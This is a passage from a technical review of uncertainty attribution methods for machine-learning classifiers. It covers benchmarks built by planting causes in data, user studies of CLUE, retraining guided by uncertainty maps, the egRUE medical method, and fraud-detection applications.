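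Explanations also tend to be less stable for ambiguous inputs. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Lipschitz estimates to measure the instability of SHAP explanations on ten tabular datasets. Aleatoric uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the trees in a random forest, correlated positively with instability on all ten (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.56). When they used a measure based on neighbouring training examples instead, the correlation was negative on three datasets. Two of those three correlations became positive when they left out the 30% of examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

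Zhu and colleagues explained class predictions, so their results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty maps. But entropy maps can be unstable near an even split for a separate reason. With two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit gap changes sign at the even split, so a barely visible change in the photograph can reverse every sign in a plain gradient map.

### What a planted cause can prove

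The experiments plant different causes and explain different quantities, and only one of them explains the predictive entropy of a classifier.

| Experiment | Planted cause | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Talbert | Value outside the training range | Epistemic uncertainty |
| Watson and colleagues, altered test data | Noise added to one feature | Predictive entropy |
| Watson and colleagues, ten features | Five features that set the noise | Log variance of the outcome |
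| Iversen and colleagues | Five noise features, or a grey digit | Predicted variance |
| Schiller and colleagues | Extreme value, or inverted patches | Variance across the ensemble |

Planting a cause tells us the correct attribution only if the model responds to that cause. If a classifier ignores a feature, setting that feature to an extreme value changes neither the probabilities nor the entropy, so the feature's correct attribution is zero. The test would count a map showing this as a failure, and a map that wrongly attributed the entropy to the feature as a success. Schiller and colleagues likewise say that Brown and Talbert's test doesn't measure correctness, because it relies on prior knowledge and ignores the model's internals.

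A method could also pass without explaining the model. For each wine, we could score every feature by how many standard deviations it lies from its training average. A feature at four standard deviations would nearly always rank first, so this method would have an almost perfect rank improvement score. It would give the same scores for any network, including an untrained one, so repeating the test on a network with random weights would identify it.

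Planting the cause in the training data is more convincing, because the model can lower its penalty by learning it. Iversen and colleagues also checked that their models' predicted variances were well calibrated and related to the actual errors, which matters most when data are scarce. In a separate test on the original red wine data, which has only 1,599 examples, they added noise to the three features each method ranked highest. The relation between predicted variance and actual error hardly changed for any method, which they attributed to the difficulty of learning uncertainty from so few examples.

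When the change is made at test time, the simplest check is to measure the entropy before and after. If altering one patch raises the entropy from 0.20 to 0.60 nats, the patch is responsible for the 0.40-nat increase. The attribution method should be tested with its normal reference image, because the unaltered image differs only in the patch and would make the test too easy. But the normal reference may differ from the altered image in other places too, so the patch's correct share need not be 0.40 nats. The experiment can therefore show whether a map finds the right region, but not whether it gives that region the right amount.

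## Evidence from users and practical applications

An uncertainty map could help people predict when a model will be uncertain, help developers improve the model, or help people make better decisions. In two small studies, students got better at predicting a model's uncertainty, but they saw altered examples instead of maps. In one experiment, using maps modestly raised the accuracy of image classifiers, for reasons that remain unclear. Nobody seems to have measured whether the maps lead to better decisions.

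### Predicting when a model will be uncertain

Antorán and colleagues ran a study with graduate students in machine learning, who stood in for practitioners in industry. In each question, the students saw one example the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. In one question from the COMPAS data on reoffending, the uncertain example was a man with one prior conviction and the certain example was a man with none. The third man also had no prior convictions, but he was of a different race from the other two.

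Four groups of ten students answered 18 questions each, half on COMPAS and half on the academic performance of law students. The groups differed only in the certain example they saw, which was CLUE's altered version of the uncertain example, a similar real example chosen by a person, a random one, or the result of one step down the uncertainty gradient. The table shows the share of correct answers.

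| Certain example | All questions | Model certain about third example | Model uncertain about third example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

CLUE's advantage came from the examples that the model was certain about. The percentages imply ten of these and eight uncertain ones. Students who saw a random example answered "uncertain" about 83% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw CLUE's. Antorán and colleagues suspect that the study's design explains this. A pilot participant had matched every third example with a similar uncertain one, so "uncertain" was a natural guess.

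The gradient step did worse than a random example and worse than answering "certain" every time, which would have scored 56%. A poor explanation of uncertainty can therefore be more misleading than a random example.

CLUE's lead over each alternative was statistically significant, with p-values below 0.00003. The tests assume that all answers are independent, but each student gave several. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider the p-values low enough to outweigh it.

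They also ran a smaller study with images. They trained a network on handwritten fours, sevens and nines after deleting 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or closely resembled one that did. They removed fours with closed tops in the same way, which left the network uncertain about both kinds of digit. Five students saw five digits labelled as certain or uncertain, then predicted the network's uncertainty about ten new ones and were right 67% of the time. Another five students also saw CLUE's altered versions of the uncertain digits and were right 88% of the time.

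Each group gave 50 answers, so the gap is only about ten answers. The second group also saw more images, and no group saw extra digits of another kind, so the improvement may not be specific to CLUE.

The students in both studies could compare complete examples. A map that divides entropy among pixels gives them less information, because it marks a region without showing what a less ambiguous image would look like. The results therefore support counterfactual examples more than path integrals or Shapley values.

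### Improving a model

Wang and colleagues used uncertainty maps to guide the training of image classifiers. They scaled each map so that its values sum to 1, and gave a pixel with the value M the weight

A = M(1 − M)

They then retrained the classifier, multiplying the features from its last convolutional layer by 1 + αA, where the constant α sets the strength of the effect. Making maps for large datasets takes a long time, so they used small training sets, from 500 images for MNIST to 4,000 for CIFAR-100. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test images, averaged over five runs.

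| Map used in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.78 | 31.62 | 12.02 | 60.64 | 48.77 |
| UA-Backprop | 91.95 | 36.48 | 12.12 | 65.13 | 51.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.98 | 34.43 | 11.89 | 64.31 | 50.65 |
| CLUE | 91.64 | 33.34 | 12.15 | 60.01 | 49.29 |

UA-Backprop's maps raised the average accuracy by 2.65 percentage points, from 48.77%. Wang and colleagues call this a 6% improvement, but the relative gain is 5.4%. Most of the gain came from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with almost none on CIFAR-100. On average, UA-Backprop's maps did 0.77 points better than those from integrated gradients. The published results don't include the variation between runs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

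It is also unclear why the maps helped. Wang and colleagues intended the factor 1 − M to filter out misleading pixels and the factor M to filter out the background. But the map sums to 1, so at most one pixel can exceed 0.5, and below 0.5 the weight M(1 − M) rises with M. A pixel with a value of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0099, while one with a value of 0.001 gets about 0.001. The method therefore amplifies the features at the most uncertain pixels instead of suppressing them. This might help simply by drawing attention to the object. A comparison with ordinary class-score maps, which also tend to mark the object, would have tested that explanation.

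Bley and colleagues improved their face classifiers by adding the images of eyeglasses or hats that they had left out of the training data. This raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. Each gain removes about one error in seven, or roughly 90 mistakes on their 30,000 test images.

The maps didn't produce this improvement, because Bley and colleagues had removed the images themselves and already knew what to add. They also don't report whether further training on the same number of other faces would have raised the accuracy too. The experiment shows what a developer could gain by discovering such a gap. Testing whether maps help developers discover it would require giving the maps to developers who don't know what is missing.

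Watson and colleagues propose using attributions to select features. In their ten-feature data, the features that determined the variance of the outcome had no effect on its mean. For one of these features, 90% of the attributions for the predicted mean lay between −0.09 and 0.10, while the corresponding interval for the predicted variance was about eight times as wide. A developer who selected features only by their effect on the predicted mean would probably discard this one and lose some of the information about when the prediction is reliable.

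The attributions ranked such features only modestly better than chance when half of the data were missing. Watson and colleagues didn't retrain a model on the selected features or fill in the missing values that ranked highest, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

Watson and colleagues also illustrate how attributions could be used in active learning. They point out that the test examples to which they had added noise had high entropy, so an active learner would tend to choose them for labelling. The attributions could then explain the choice by identifying the altered feature. They didn't have any examples labelled or compare the accuracy of models trained with and without the explanations. An explanation might even persuade someone to skip an example if the feature responsible turned out to be a faulty measurement.

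### Medical use

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, published in August 2026, describes a method called egRUE for medical classifiers. A decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features. If xᵢ is the value of feature i and x̂ᵢ its reconstruction, the feature's contribution is

wᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

where wᵢ is the feature's share of the total importance for the prediction. The uncertainty score is the sum of these contributions. Suppose two features have reconstruction errors of 0.4 and 0.1 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Their contributions are 0.10 and 0.075, and the score is 0.175.

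This differs from dividing entropy because the score doesn't measure how the class probabilities are spread. A familiar but ambiguous image could have probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), which give an entropy of 0.69 nats, but still be reconstructed almost perfectly and score near zero. An unfamiliar image could be reconstructed poorly and score high even if the classifier is nearly certain.

The paper proves that the prediction error lies between two constant multiples of the score, assuming the network's layers are invertible and the classifier is well trained. Those assumptions exclude the ambiguous case. A perfect reconstruction gives a score of zero, but the prediction can still be wrong.

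The experiments fit this difference between the measures. egRUE scored an AUROC of 0.977 at detecting retinal scans of conditions absent from the training data, while entropy scored 0.386, which is worse than chance. Both scored 0.812 at detecting wrong predictions about colorectal cancer.

In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked. The explanation attributed 0.48 of the 0.916 uncertainty score to the feature "smoker". An oncologist said that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. The explanation led to a specific request for data, but the example doesn't show whether that data would have corrected the prediction.

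The researchers also asked five medical experts to assess nine classifications of blood cells. For each cell, the experts saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had changed their confidence. Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, so the score alone often did not stop them from accepting errors.

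The explanations generally raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions with low uncertainty and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where a doctor most needs a warning. In four of the 15 responses to these cases, the experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because, they said, the map matched their own sources of doubt. A doctor can therefore come to trust a wrong diagnosis because the explanation highlights a sensible region.

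The study measured how the experts felt about a prediction, and didn't test whether they classified more cells correctly. Every expert saw the explanation second, and the paper describes no group that looked at the cells again without one, so some of the changes in confidence may have come from the second look.

Few other studies appear to have shown people how uncertainty divides among input features. Sun and colleagues recruited 12 people to evaluate written explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) tested a visual explanation, Unsupervised DeepView, but it isn't a pixel attribution map. In the 2025 study, 100 participants rated their trust in two models, one of which the researchers had designed to be more uncertain. The more uncertain model scored 3.51 and the other 2.91, with lower numbers meaning more trust. The difference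 is about half a standard deviation, but everyone in this comparison saw the visual explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation contributed.

The closest evidence on decisions is the earlier diabetic retinopathy experiment, in which referring patients by uncertainty about severe grades missed fewer of those who needed treatment than referring them by entropy. That experiment was a simulation in which a fixed rule chose the referrals, and it split the uncertainty among classes instead of pixels. A direct test of pixel maps would give some doctors only the entropy and others the entropy with a map, then compare their diagnoses.

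### Fraud detection

Perez and colleagues developed their path-integral method at Featurespace, a company in Cambridge that makes fraud-detection software. Featurespace writes that the method allows it to deploy "honest and transparent models" that show the evidence against a decision as well as the evidence for it. This is the company's description of its own product. It gives no results for fraud detection and mentions financial transactions only as one kind of input that a model might classify.

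Featurespace's account uses digits and photographs of celebrities as examples. In three photographs labelled "not smiling", the maps marked features that people associate with smiles, such as the curve of the upper lip. These examples can't show how well the method would work on a transaction, which may combine amounts and times with categories such as the type of merchant. The method would need an autoencoder that generates realistic transactions, and an analyst would have to understand the result.

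A separate technical disclosure by Sutton, Anderson and colleagues, *SYSTEM AND METHOD FOR EXPLAINABLE DEEP LEARNING FRAUD DETECTION SCORES*, describes a way to explain a fraud score through concepts defined from past transactions. David Sutton and Piotr Skalski are named on both this disclosure and the path-integral paper. The system links each concept to details of the transaction, so an analyst can see what raised the score, but it does not explain why the model might be uncertain.
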